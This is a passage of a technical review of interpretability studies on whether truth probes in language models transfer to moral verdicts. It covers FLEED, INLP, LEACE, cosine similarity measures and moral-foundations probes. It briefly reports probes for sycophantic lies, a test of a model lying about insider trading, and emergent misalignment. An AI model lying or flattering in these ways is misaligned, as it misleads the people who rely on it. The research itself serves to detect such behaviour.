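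| Whether the verdict's tone matches the action's | Near 1.0 | No |
| How likely the reply is as text | Possibly high | Probably |
| Whether most people would agree with the reply | Near 1.0 | Yes |
| Whether it is a good reply for an assistant to give | Near 1.0 | Yes |

A probe trained on moral statements might detect matching tone rather than moral truth. "I stole her purse" and "This is wrong" are both negative, so a model might encode that they go together without encoding that the theft is wrong. A probe trained on facts has no reason to learn this property, because statements like "Copper is a metal" and "Copper is a gas" don't differ in tone. Matching tone could affect that probe only if the model represents it as one case of some broader kind of fit. Scenarios whose tone doesn't match their morality would test this. For instance, telling a friend that her father has died is unpleasant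 but acceptable, while enjoying a meal and slipping out without paying is wrong but sounds mostly pleasant.

The likelihood of the text is harder to dismiss as an explanation. FLEED's true claims are widely known facts in their usual form, and its false claims are altered versions, so in most cases the true claim is probably the more likely text. After a description of a theft, a model trained as an assistant is also more likely to produce "This is wrong." than "This is not wrong." If a probe for likely text, like the one Marks and Tegmark trained, ranked the moral verdicts nearly as well as the factual probes did, likelihood would be the simpler explanation. Ying and colleagues report neither this test nor a baseline based on the wording alone.

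The results also cannot show whether the probes detect truth or consensus, because the prompt for the empirical facts asked for uncontroversial claims and the ETHICS labels are just as widely accepted.

The fictional statement "Peter Pan can fly" counts as true in FLEED, and probes trained on the other types of statement rank fictional statements correctly. "Peter Pan can fly" isn't literally true, so these probes can't be detecting only literal truth about the world. They may be detecting something like whether an informed speaker would say the statement in that context, which also applies to a fitting moral verdict. The transfer to moral statements is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the model treats "theft is wrong" as any more a fact about the world than "Peter Pan can fly".

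### Analyses that leave the moral verdicts out

Parts of the paper use the abbreviation "FLED", with one E fewer, without defining it. It appears to mean the four non-ethical types. Some figure captions refer to "four truth types", and one lists definitional, empirical, fictional and logical as the types that transfer well to each other.

If that is right, several of the paper's findings do not cover moral verdicts. The comparison of base and post-trained models, for example, concerns how factual probes transfer to sycophancy. To check the quality of the data, Ying and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the directions in which they vary most and found true and false statements mixed together, which suggests that no crude difference separates them. The plot's caption mentions four truth types, so this check seems to have left out the moral verdicts, which have the most unusual format.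 The ethical set does appear in the experiments that remove one type's truth information and test what remains.

It is unclear whether the researchers chose the layer by average transfer across all five statement types (FLEED, as in the text) or only the four non-ethical ones (FLED, as in the figure caption). If they left out the ethical type, the moral scores are a fair test, though they may understate what the best layer for moral statements could do. If they included it, they chose the layer partly because moral transfer was good there, then reported transfer on the same data, which would inflate the scores. The inflation would probably be small, since they tried only every fifth layer of the 70B model and the scores come from thousands of examples.

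### Predicting the model's own moral errors

In the other experiment that crosses facts with morals, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) instead trained classifiers to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was wrong. They used 1,000 questions from each of six subjects, including general knowledge (from TriviaQA) and moral judgment (from ETHICS). An answer to a moral question counted as wrong if it disagreed with the ETHICS label.

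Their linear classifiers use the activity of individual neurons in the small networks inside each layer, rather than hidden states. Each neuron's activity is scaled by how strongly the neuron can affect the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 such neurons, but training gives most of them a weight of zero, so each classifier relies on a small subset.

| Model | General to moral | Moral to general | Moral to moral | Moral test items |
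|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 124 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 192 |
| Nemotron Mini 4B | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 66 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |

The best result, 0.88 in Llama, is the least reliable. It comes from 26 test items and is higher than the score of the classifier trained on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi's 95% interval for that classifier's score runs from 0.54 to 0.94. Weighting each model by its number of moral test items lowers average general-to-moral transfer from 0.63 to about 0.59. Transfer is essentially at chance in Phi, the model with the most moral test items.

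But the weak moral scores look like the usual loss on a new subject. Transfer from general knowledge to morality scored 0.63, above the average of 0.56 for all transfers between different subjects, and only the two transfers between law and science scored higher. Classifiers trained on general knowledge also did better on moral questions than on science questions (0.60). In the other direction, classifiers trained on moral questions predicted errors in general knowledge better than those trained on any other subject except general knowledge itself.

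Transfer might be so much weaker here than in FLEED for several reasons. Whether a model is about to make a mistake is a different property from whether a statement it is given is true, and a model that makes a confident mistake may show no sign of it. The selection of neurons is also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. If many neurons carry a shared signal, a classifier that uses only a few of them for one subject can easily miss the ones that would work for another.

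The answer format may also matter. The moral questions have two possible answers, while the general knowledge questions are open-ended. If a model condemns too many harmless actions, most of its moral errors will be answers of "wrong", and a classifier trained on moral questions can do well just by detecting which answer the model gave. That would raise the moral-to-moral score without helping on the general knowledge questions. It might also explain why some transfers to morality scored below chance, such as the 0.26 from law to morality in Phi.

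### Studies that come close

A few other studies have most of what a direct test needs. Kozlowski and colleagues have a truth probe and a morality probe for the same models, but their description of the methods includes no test of either probe on the other's data. This test would take little extra work, though their moral labels apply to actions rather than verdicts.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's facts to statements with moral content. It tested models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, which is called emergent misalignment. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, falsehoods about historical evil scored 0.28 higher in the misaligned Llama 3.3 70B than in the original model. These falsehoods include endorsements of well-known figures who committed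 atrocities, but also denials that atrocities happened, which are factual claims. The increase suggests that a factual probe responds to changes in how a model processes morally charged statements, but it doesn't measure how well the probe ranks fitting moral verdicts above unfitting ones.

Liu and colleagues ran the largest of the earlier transfer experiments, but it provides less evidence on this question. They tested on three held-out kinds of task, none of which was moral judgment, so their main scores don't specifically measure how well probes perform on it.

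## Is there one shared direction, or several that overlap?

Ying and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that separates true from false in every kind of statement they tested, including moral verdicts. They also found directions that do this for only one kind. The number of directions is much less certain, because the usual method of counting them can produce several directions from a single difference between true and false statements.

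### Perfect transfer without a single direction

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first varies with truth in general, the second only with factual truth, and the third only with whether a moral verdict fits.

| Statement | General | Factual | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| False fact | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fitting verdict | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Unfitting verdict | −1 | 0 | −1 |

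A difference-of-means probe trained on the facts has weights (2, 2, 0). It gives fitting verdicts a score of 2 and unfitting ones −2, so its AUROC on moral statements is 1.0. A probe trained on the verdicts has weights (2, 0, 2) and works just as well on facts. Both probes transfer perfectly, but they point 60 degrees apart and neither points along the general direction. The factual probe also misses half of the moral signal, which its AUROC does not show.

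Poor transfer is just as ambiguous. The model may have no shared truth direction, or the probe's training data may have been too narrow to find it. Probes trained on FLEED barely detected sycophantic lies, but when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all of their datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. The model therefore had a direction that worked on all the datasets, and probes trained on narrower data had missed it.

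A jointly trained probe may still combine a different direction for each kind of statement, as the single probe of Azizian and colleagues seemed to do. Ying and colleagues suggest that their own general directions may be sums of specific ones. For moral verdicts, the ordinary transfer result is therefore better evidence of overlap, because the factual probes were trained without moral labels and so could not have added a separate moral direction to their weights.

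### Measuring the overlap between two probes

The obvious way to compare two probes is the cosine similarity of their weights:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Azizian and colleagues used this measure to describe truth directions for different tasks as nearly orthogonal.

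Cosine similarity treats every axis as equally important, even if the hidden states hardly vary along it. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Now suppose the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.1. A typical hidden state might be (10, 0.3), which the probes score as 10.9 and 9.1. The scores are close because the second number, which the probes weight in opposite directions, is too small to change them much.

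Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by including the covariance matrix of the test data, Σ, which records how much the hidden states vary along each axis and how the axes vary together:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

In the example, the similarity is (100 − 0.9) / (100 + 0.9) = 99.1 / 100.9 ≈ 0.98, so the two probes are nearly the same for this data.

FLEED has the same problem on a larger scale. Hidden states in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 200. Each factual type has only about 1,200 statements, so a huge number of sets of probe weights would fit the training labels equally well, and these sets can differ freely along axes where the data vary little. Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of probes, including the definitional and empirical pair, even though the definitional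 probe ranked empirical facts almost perfectly.

Across all pairs of datasets, ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.56), while Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounted for 98%. In simulations, the Mahalanobis version accounted for at least 95% under every distribution tested, while the ordinary version sometimes accounted for only 1%.

The 98% figure is less surprising than it sounds. The quantity aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between those scores. One probe was trained on the same kind of statement as the test data and ranks the test statements almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate closely with it will usually transfer well too. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good transfer, since both probes could be responding to something like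 sentence length. Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the tight relationship to future work, but this overlap between the two measures seems to explain most of it.

The measure also can't be used to predict whether a factual probe will work on a new set of moral statements, because computing it requires a probe already trained on labelled moral statements. Anyone with those labels could test the factual probe directly. Still, the comparison shows that a low ordinary cosine similarity is poor evidence for separate directions.

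Ordinary cosine similarity can also be too high. Suppose researchers find directions for cruelty and betrayal by taking the average for each concept's sentences and subtracting the average for the same set of neutral sentences. The shared neutral average makes the two directions look more alike. If the three averages were unrelated and equally long, this alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.5. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* avoids the problem by matching each moral concept with its own non-moral sentences. FLEED's probes also avoid it, because each kind of true statement has its own false counterparts.

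### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the boldest claim for a single direction in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen 2.5 14B 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

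They next asked the model to judge statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", and found a truth axis from its hidden states. The statements' positions on this axis correlated at 0.995 with their positions on the axis from the value statements. Simple sums gave a similar result. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model represents "good" and "true" along one dimension, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. They also found a stable axis for value judgments in the middle layers of all eight models they examined.

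The two axes could point in different directions and still give a correlation of 0.995, because positions on any two axes that cleanly separate the same two clusters will correlate strongly. Suppose true statements sit near +1 on two axes at right angles to each other, and false ones near −1 on both, with independent noise of 0.1 on each. The positions would have a correlation of 0.99, even though the axes have a cosine similarity of zero. The result does show transfer from values to facts, because the axis from the value statements separates true from false statements about letters. Lu and colleagues say that the shared axis isn't identical to the axes for the individual tasks.

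The value statements in this experiment have no correct answers, only the answers the model gave, so what transfers is not quite moral truth. The model was about to give an answer in both tasks, so the axis may reflect whether it is about to approve of a statement, for whatever reason. That would still be a shared direction for moral and factual judgment, but a less specific one than a direction for truth. FLEED is a useful complement because its prompts don't ask the model for a judgment.

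### Removing directions one at a time

Instead of comparing probes, researchers can remove a direction and see what a new probe can still find. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced the standard method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, as a way to strip information such as gender from representations of text. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights w.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along w, so that h becomes h − (w · h / w · w) w.
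3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states.

After the second step, the first probe gives every statement the same score. A new probe may still succeed by using directions at right angles to those already removed. The process stops when new probes do no better than chance, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Ying and colleagues used a two-stage version called Stratified INLP. In the first stage, they trained probes on all the domains together, so the directions the probes found should be general. They removed these directions, then did the same for directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they ran INLP separately on each domain, using the information that was left.

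The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test in which a model may lie about insider trading, so its accuracy on moral verdicts was somewhere in that range. The next four general directions also did well across domains.

After the shared directions were removed, new probes could still separate true from false within each domain with high accuracy, but most were near chance on the other domains. This suggests that some of the model's information about whether a moral verdict fits is no use for judging facts. That information could be specifically moral, or it could be as simple as whether the verdict's tone matches the action's.

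The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions the researchers removed before the second stage:

| Part of the paper | Shared by all domains | Shared by smaller groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | 5 | 3 for "FLED"; 6 for definitional, empirical and fictional | 14 |
| Caption of the main results | 4 | None mentioned | 4 |
| Appendix caption on shared directions | 5 | 3 for the honesty benchmarks; 4 for "FLED"; 10 for definitional, empirical and fictional | 22 |
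| Appendix chart of specific directions | Not given | Not given | 21 |

The last two rows could describe the same run with a counting error of one, but nothing in the paper reconciles them with the other two. The released code might resolve the conflict. It matters less for the moral verdicts than for the facts. If "FLED" means the four non-ethical types, as it appears to, then in every version the moral verdicts were used to train only the four or five directions shared by all domains, because the smaller groups excluded them.

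### Why the count may be too high

A bigger problem is that INLP can find several directions where there is arguably one. Suppose true statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), with more noise in the second number. A logistic regression probe may rely almost entirely on the first number. Removing that direction leaves averages of about (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a second probe also succeeds. INLP has then found two perpendicular truth directions, although the true and false averages differ along only one line.

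*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found this pattern in experiments on gender. Removing the single line between the two averages protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The extra rounds had other effects, but these seemed to come from shrinking the space rather than removing subtler gender information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer also note in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that INLP makes random changes to hidden states while removing the information it targets.

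Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP isn't ideal for erasing a concept. They use it because it produces several accurate directions at right angles to one another, and it works well for showing that such directions exist. But the five general directions could all be parts of one broad difference between true and false statements. The directions left in the second stage are better evidence of something separate, because part of a general difference should still work on the other domains, and most of these directions did not.

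### Erasing moral truth, and erasing factual truth

Ying and colleagues also used a more exact method called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to a set of hidden states that leaves them uncorrelated with a label. For a label with two values, such as whether a verdict fits, the change amounts to the following:

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

s(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

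h′ = h − s(h) δ

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average hidden states for fitting and unfitting verdicts, μ is the overall average, and Σ is again the covariance matrix. The middle line is a probe score, scaled so that fitting verdicts score 1 higher on average than unfitting ones. Subtracting this score times δ from each hidden state therefore makes the two averages equal. A linear probe trained on the altered hidden states then can't do better than always giving the same answer.

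That guarantee concerns the error a probe minimises during training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it does not strictly force AUROC down to 0.5, but in Ying and colleagues' experiments, AUROC on the erased domain fell to about 0.5.

Ying and colleagues erased one FLEED type at a time and then trained new probes on every type. After they erased moral truth, new probes trained on moral verdicts performed at chance, while those trained and tested on any one kind of factual statement did as well as before. When they instead erased one factual type, such as empirical truth, probes trained and tested on moral verdicts did essentially as well as before. They take this as evidence that each domain has its own directions.

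This is a fairly weak test of separateness because LEACE removes at most one direction when the label has two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows. Another kind of truth survives unless its average activations for true and false statements differ along exactly that direction. If the moral and factual directions were only ten degrees apart, erasing one would leave a small part of the other, and that might be enough for a new probe if the activations had little noise.

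The results for transfer after erasure are more informative. If a probe trained on moral verdicts works on definitions but stops working once empirical truth is erased, it must have depended on something that definitions share with empirical facts. Ying and colleagues found many such cases, in which a new probe still transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. One general direction plus one specific to each domain would not easily produce this pattern, so the pattern is their best evidence for directions shared by some kinds of truth and not others. They don't state in the paper's text which transfers to and from moral verdicts failed.

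### The capacity model

To summarise these results, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that divides the truth-related part of the hidden state into compartments, one for each possible group of domains. For example, one compartment holds directions shared only by ethical, definitional and logical truth. Each compartment c has a capacity, d(c), which represents the number of dimensions it contains. A probe trained on domain A relies on compartment c to a degree w(A, c), which can't exceed d(c).

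The model predicts how far a probe trained on A will score above chance on B by adding up its reliance on every compartment that includes both:

transfer(A → B) ≈ Σ w(A, c), over all groups c containing A and B

Erasing domain E removes every group containing E from the sum. A computer then searches for the capacities and reliances that best match the scores observed before and after erasure. The search includes a penalty proportional to the total capacity, which favours explanations with fewer and smaller compartments.

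Ying and colleagues found the highest capacities in compartments shared by three to six domains, such as the one shared by the ethical, definitional and logical domains. Neither a compartment shared by all domains nor the single-domain compartments received most of the capacity. If this is right, moral truth overlaps with several kinds of factual truth, but not with all of them in the same way.

The paper says the fit "mathematically validates" the hypothesis, which is too strong, because the model's assumptions favour this kind of answer. In the model, every erasure destroys the compartment shared by all domains, because the erased domain is one of them. That compartment therefore can't explain any score that survives an erasure, and a compartment for a single domain can't explain transfer to another. Whenever transfer survives, the model has to assign some capacity to a compartment shared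 by some domains but not all.

But LEACE removes only one direction, so it can leave some of what the erased domain shares with the others. Suppose the truth of each kind of statement is represented by ±1 on a general direction and ±1 on a direction private to that kind, with no directions shared by only some kinds. For empirical statements, the two values are always equal, so LEACE removes the direction along which they are equal, which erases empirical truth completely. But a true definition or a fitting moral verdict keeps +½ on the general direction and gains −½ on the empirical one, and a false definition or unfitting verdict has the opposite signs. A new probe trained on definitions would therefore still rank moral verdicts perfectly. Under the capacity model, this result would imply a compartment that definitions and morals share without empirical facts, even though this example has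 no such compartment.

The model also treats contributions as additive, although AUROC can't exceed 1.0 however many directions a probe uses. The complete transfer failures after erasure are still evidence of partial sharing, because the example with only general and private parts doesn't produce them. The estimate of three to six domains has much weaker support.

### How often a single direction appears

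Whether one direction works for both factual and moral statements is a separate question from whether only one truth direction exists, and the evidence suggests opposite answers to the two questions.

| Experiment | Models | Does one direction work for facts and morals? | Are there other directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, with a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, for moral verdicts | Yes |
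| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | Yes, for the model's own judgments | Probably |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | Weakly on average, and not in every model | Not tested |

The positive results cover three models and come from two quite different methods, supervised probes and principal component analysis. Vaddi and Vaddi tested more models, but they were predicting a model's own mistakes, so their weak results don't contradict the others. Testing the truth and morality probes of Kozlowski and colleagues on each other's data would add eight models, more than any experiment so far.

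No experiment supports the view that only one direction exists, even for facts alone. Bürger and colleagues needed two directions to explain negation. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) started from a difference-of-means direction for factual truth and found others at right angles to it that could also reliably change a model's true-or-false answers. Those directions might represent related properties such as certainty. This problem makes truth directions hard to count in general, because a space with thousands of dimensions almost always contains a second direction that correlates with truth.

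A more useful question is how much of the moral signal lies along directions that can be found from facts alone. The general directions in Stratified INLP can't be used to measure this, because they were trained partly on moral labels. Researchers could instead train one probe on all four non-moral types in FLEED and test it on the moral verdicts, to see whether broad factual training finds a direction that extends to morals. They could then remove the directions found this way, train a new moral probe, and measure how much its score drops. A drop from above 0.95 to 0.6 would mean that most of what the model encodes about moral verdicts is shared with facts. If the score stayed at 0.95, the model would also encode enough separate information to classify the verdicts without the shared directions.

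## Do moral probes transfer even to other moral statements?

A probe trained on one set of moral statements can fail on another. In Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for FLEED's main result, a probe trained on everyday moral judgments was right only 51% of the time on questions about justice. If moral probes transfer this poorly, a factual probe's score on moral statements will depend on which moral statements the researchers choose. FLEED uses only the everyday scenarios in ETHICS, so its result may not extend to statements about fairness, duty or character.

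Studies of whether moral probes transfer to other moral statements don't test probes trained on plain facts, so they offer only indirect evidence about factual-to-moral transfer. Some of the failures they report probably come from thresholds and question wording, and have little to do with how models represent morality.

### Five kinds of moral question

Hendrycks and colleagues divided ETHICS into five parts. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a separate logistic regression probe on each part and tested it on the other four, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They turned every item into a prompt that asks for answer (A) or (B), and the probe reads the hidden state of the last token. The questions differ from part to part, and so does what the label records:

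| Part of ETHICS | Question in the prompt | Could a good–bad signal alone give the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | Yes |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? | Probably |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | Should this scenario occur? | Probably |
| Virtue | Does this behavior reflect this trait? | No, because the trait may be a bad one |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is preferable? | No, because the order is random |

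In Llama 3.3 70B, probes were about 84% (utilitarianism) to 95% (virtue) accurate on the kind of question they were trained on, but they did much worse on other kinds. At layer 52 of 80, the deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue, and the commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice. Xu and colleagues give only these two of the twenty transfer scores as numbers in their text and show the rest in a heatmap. They describe the deontology and utilitarianism probes as transferring moderately well, and the justice and commonsense probes as failing badly.

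The pattern also varied by model. In a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, commonsense probes failed on all four other parts. In Mistral 7B, probes trained on the other parts were close to chance on virtue, and transfer to virtue was similarly poor in two Qwen models. The way virtue is labeled may explain this. If a prompt pairs a cruel act with the trait "cruel", the correct answer is yes, so there is no reason to expect a probe that detects good versus bad to work.

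Xu and colleagues conclude that the uneven transfer rules out a single good–bad dimension. If there were only one, they argue, every probe would find it and transfer about equally well everywhere.

### Thresholds and templates

That conclusion is too strong, because the scores are accuracies, and differences in threshold alone can make transfer accuracy uneven. Suppose a model has a single good–bad axis. In one dataset, unacceptable items are at 0 on this axis and acceptable items are at 12. In another, unacceptable items are at 10 and acceptable items are at 12. A probe trained on the first dataset sets its threshold at 6, so it classifies everything in the second as acceptable and is right half the time, no better than chance. A probe trained on the second sets its threshold at 11 and classifies the first perfectly. Both probes use the same direction and differ only in their thresholds.

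This explanation fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the probes assigned high probabilities to their answers even when transfer failed. The gap between the probes' confidence and their accuracy exceeded 0.4 in the bad cases, so a probe that was right half the time would typically have assigned its answers probabilities above 90%. The first probe in the example would also be overconfident, because items at 10 are almost as far above its threshold as the acceptable items it was trained on. Xu and colleagues attribute the confident errors to features that the different kinds of moral question share. Reporting AUROC would have shown whether those features also rank the answers correctly.

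The 67% for virtue is also hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues don't report the share of each answer in the virtue test set, though they weighted the two answers equally in training. If four in five traits in the test set did not fit the behavior, answering "no" every time would be 80% accurate.

Wording is a more serious problem. In checks run after submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues rephrased test scenarios without changing their meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. They acknowledge that the probes rely partly on words specific to how each part of ETHICS was built. They also shifted the model's activations along the probes' directions, which changed whether it preferred (A) or (B) but did not make its moral answers more accurate. The probes read the last token before the answer, so they may have partly learned which letter the model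 was about to output.

Xu and colleagues still argue that if the probes relied on surface wording, they would have transferred uniformly. That would be true of wording cues shared by all five parts. But a probe that relied on cues specific to one part's template would work on that part and fail on the others, which is the same pattern that separate moral dimensions would produce.

One of their results does connect disagreement between moral probes to what the models do. They ran the deontology and utilitarianism probes on the same scenarios and calculated a conflict score:

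C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities, and each c is that probe's confidence, 2|p − 0.5|. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give a score of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, while 0.95 and 0.45 give only 0.05, because the second probe's confidence is just 0.1. The models then answered each scenario ten times. Answers varied more when the score was higher, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in the three models tested.

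Correlations of that size account for roughly a tenth of the variation. Xu and colleagues also note that harder scenarios could cause both the conflict and the inconsistent answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, nearly half of the scenarios had a conflict score of zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that heavy training as an assistant may have partly merged the two kinds of judgment into a simpler distinction between acceptable and unacceptable. That suggestion is in tension with ruling out a single dimension.

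### What moral directions have in common

Comparing the probes' directions avoids the threshold problem. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* does this for the six categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learns to separate sentences about one concern from matched neutral sentences, using 32 training pairs. In OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, the six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic, using the same method.

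With a similarity of 0.26 between the six directions, a single probe can be closer to all of them than they are to each other. Suppose each direction consists of a part common to all six and a part of its own, at right angles to everything else. The common part then makes up 26% of each direction's squared length, and a probe pointing along it would have a cosine similarity of √0.26, or about 0.51, with each direction.

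This result depends on the matched neutral sentences. When the study compared the non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences instead, their average similarity rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the moral figure.

But these probes detect moral content rather than good or bad conduct, so the common part isn't necessarily a good–bad dimension. It might also reflect emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. The study proposes testing this with emotional but non-moral sentences and matched neutral versions, but did not run that control.

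The same study has the clearest evidence that thresholds can fail while directions transfer. It applied probes trained on plain moral sentences to short stories about dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. With their original thresholds, the care and fairness probes transferred well, but the authority and loyalty probes were near chance. When the study checked only whether each story scored higher than its own neutral counterpart, the probes for all six concerns were right more than 95% of the time. This comparison is somewhat easier than AUROC, which also compares stories with unrelated neutral texts. Still, the result shows that failures like the ones Xu and colleagues report can occur without any change in the useful direction.

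The original directions also account for only a small part of what probes learn from the dilemmas. The study trained a new probe for each pair of conflicting concerns, such as care against authority, and measured how much of its direction lay in the plane defined by the two original directions. At the best layer, the average was 12%, compared with 4% for planes defined by two unrelated concerns. The rest may reflect the conflict itself, or just the difference between a story and a plain sentence.

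The study estimated the six directions again in OLMo-2 7B from vignettes written by psychologists, and the results were surprisingly different. The two versions of the same direction had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different concerns, such as care and loyalty, were more similar within the study's own dataset, averaging 0.41 with the same method. Part of the gap is an artifact, because five vignettes per concern give a noisy estimate and a shared neutral baseline inflates similarity within a dataset. The FLEED probes also showed that directions with a low cosine similarity can still rank statements in much the same way.

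Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between datasets in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They computed directions for five moral concerns from short scenarios, then used them to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In seven base models, the directions separated the posts better than chance for all 35 combinations of model and concern, with AUROCs above 0.55. The strongest result would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.69 if the scores of the two groups of posts followed bell curves of equal width. These figures are for the best layer in each case, so transfer at a typical layer was weaker.

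Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several dimensions, against theories that reduce it to harm. Their two methods of computing a direction make this hard to establish. One subtracts the average for the other concerns from the average for the target concern, which removes whatever all the concerns share, so a common moral dimension could be present in every model and still not appear in those directions. The other contrasts moral violations with breaches of social convention, which keeps what separates the two, but neither method compares right with wrong.

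### A shared space of endorsement

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports a structure between these extremes. It covers six moral systems in 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system has its own direction, but all the directions lie in a shared "endorsement subspace", which has only a few dimensions, far fewer than the hidden state. One system's direction can also replace another's in causal tests, although how well this works depends on the target.

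Moving a hidden state along one direction can also move it along another, distinct direction. If the two are 60 degrees apart, moving the state two units along one also moves it one unit along the other. Whether researchers consider two such directions separate or the same might therefore depend on whether they measured only angles or only effects.

The word "endorsement" also recalls the axis that Lu and colleagues found, which tracked whether a model was about to approve of a statement, moral or factual. If the subspace concerns approval in general, a factual probe might point partly into it and transfer to moral statements, but still miss signals along the subspace's other directions. Similarly, according to the subspace study, security defences built around a single moral direction miss attacks that use other directions in the same subspace. But the study compares only six moral systems,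 so it doesn't establish whether factual truth belongs in the subspace too.

### A method devised for truth, applied to harm

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, is a way to look for a truth direction without labels. It makes two copies of a statement, adds "Yes" to one and "No" to the other, and trains a linear probe to give each copy a probability, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

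The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for a claim and its denial don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. Nothing in the formula is specific to truth, so any property that reverses when "Yes" becomes "No" could satisfy it. The formula also can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the total unchanged.

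*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, the statements differ only by the word "not". The trained probe gives each statement a belief score, (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) / 2, which should be near 1 for safe statements and near 0 for harmful ones.

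They also measured how often the scores contradict each other. If q⁺ and q⁻ are the probabilities for the harmful statement, the contradiction index is

p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

The index is the chance that the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, if the two probabilities are treated as independent. When the probe gives 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, the index is about 0.17. A probe that always gives 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

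A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had consistently separated safe from harmful statements, but not in the others. In the first group, the probe probably depended on what "not" means, since an extra word in the same place did not have the same effect.

CCS searches for a new direction in every dataset, and Sadiekh and colleagues trained their probes on the harm pairs themselves, so finding harmlessness with a method devised for truth doesn't show that the two share a direction. To test transfer, one would train CCS on plain facts and apply the resulting probe to the harm pairs unchanged. Even success would be ambiguous, because many of the harmful statements are also false, and an ordinary truth probe could separate them without detecting harm. Harmless falsehoods such as "Cats are reptiles" would help to show which property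 a probe detects, because a harm probe should score them like the safe statements and a truth probe should score them like the harmful ones.

### What this means for a truth probe

Three pictures of how models represent morality fit at least some of these results, and they make different predictions:

| Picture | Moral probe on other moral data | Factual probe on several moral datasets |
|---|---|---|
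| One good–bad dimension | High AUROC, even where the threshold fails | Similar results on all of them |
| Separate moral dimensions | AUROC near 0.5 | Success on one says little about the others |
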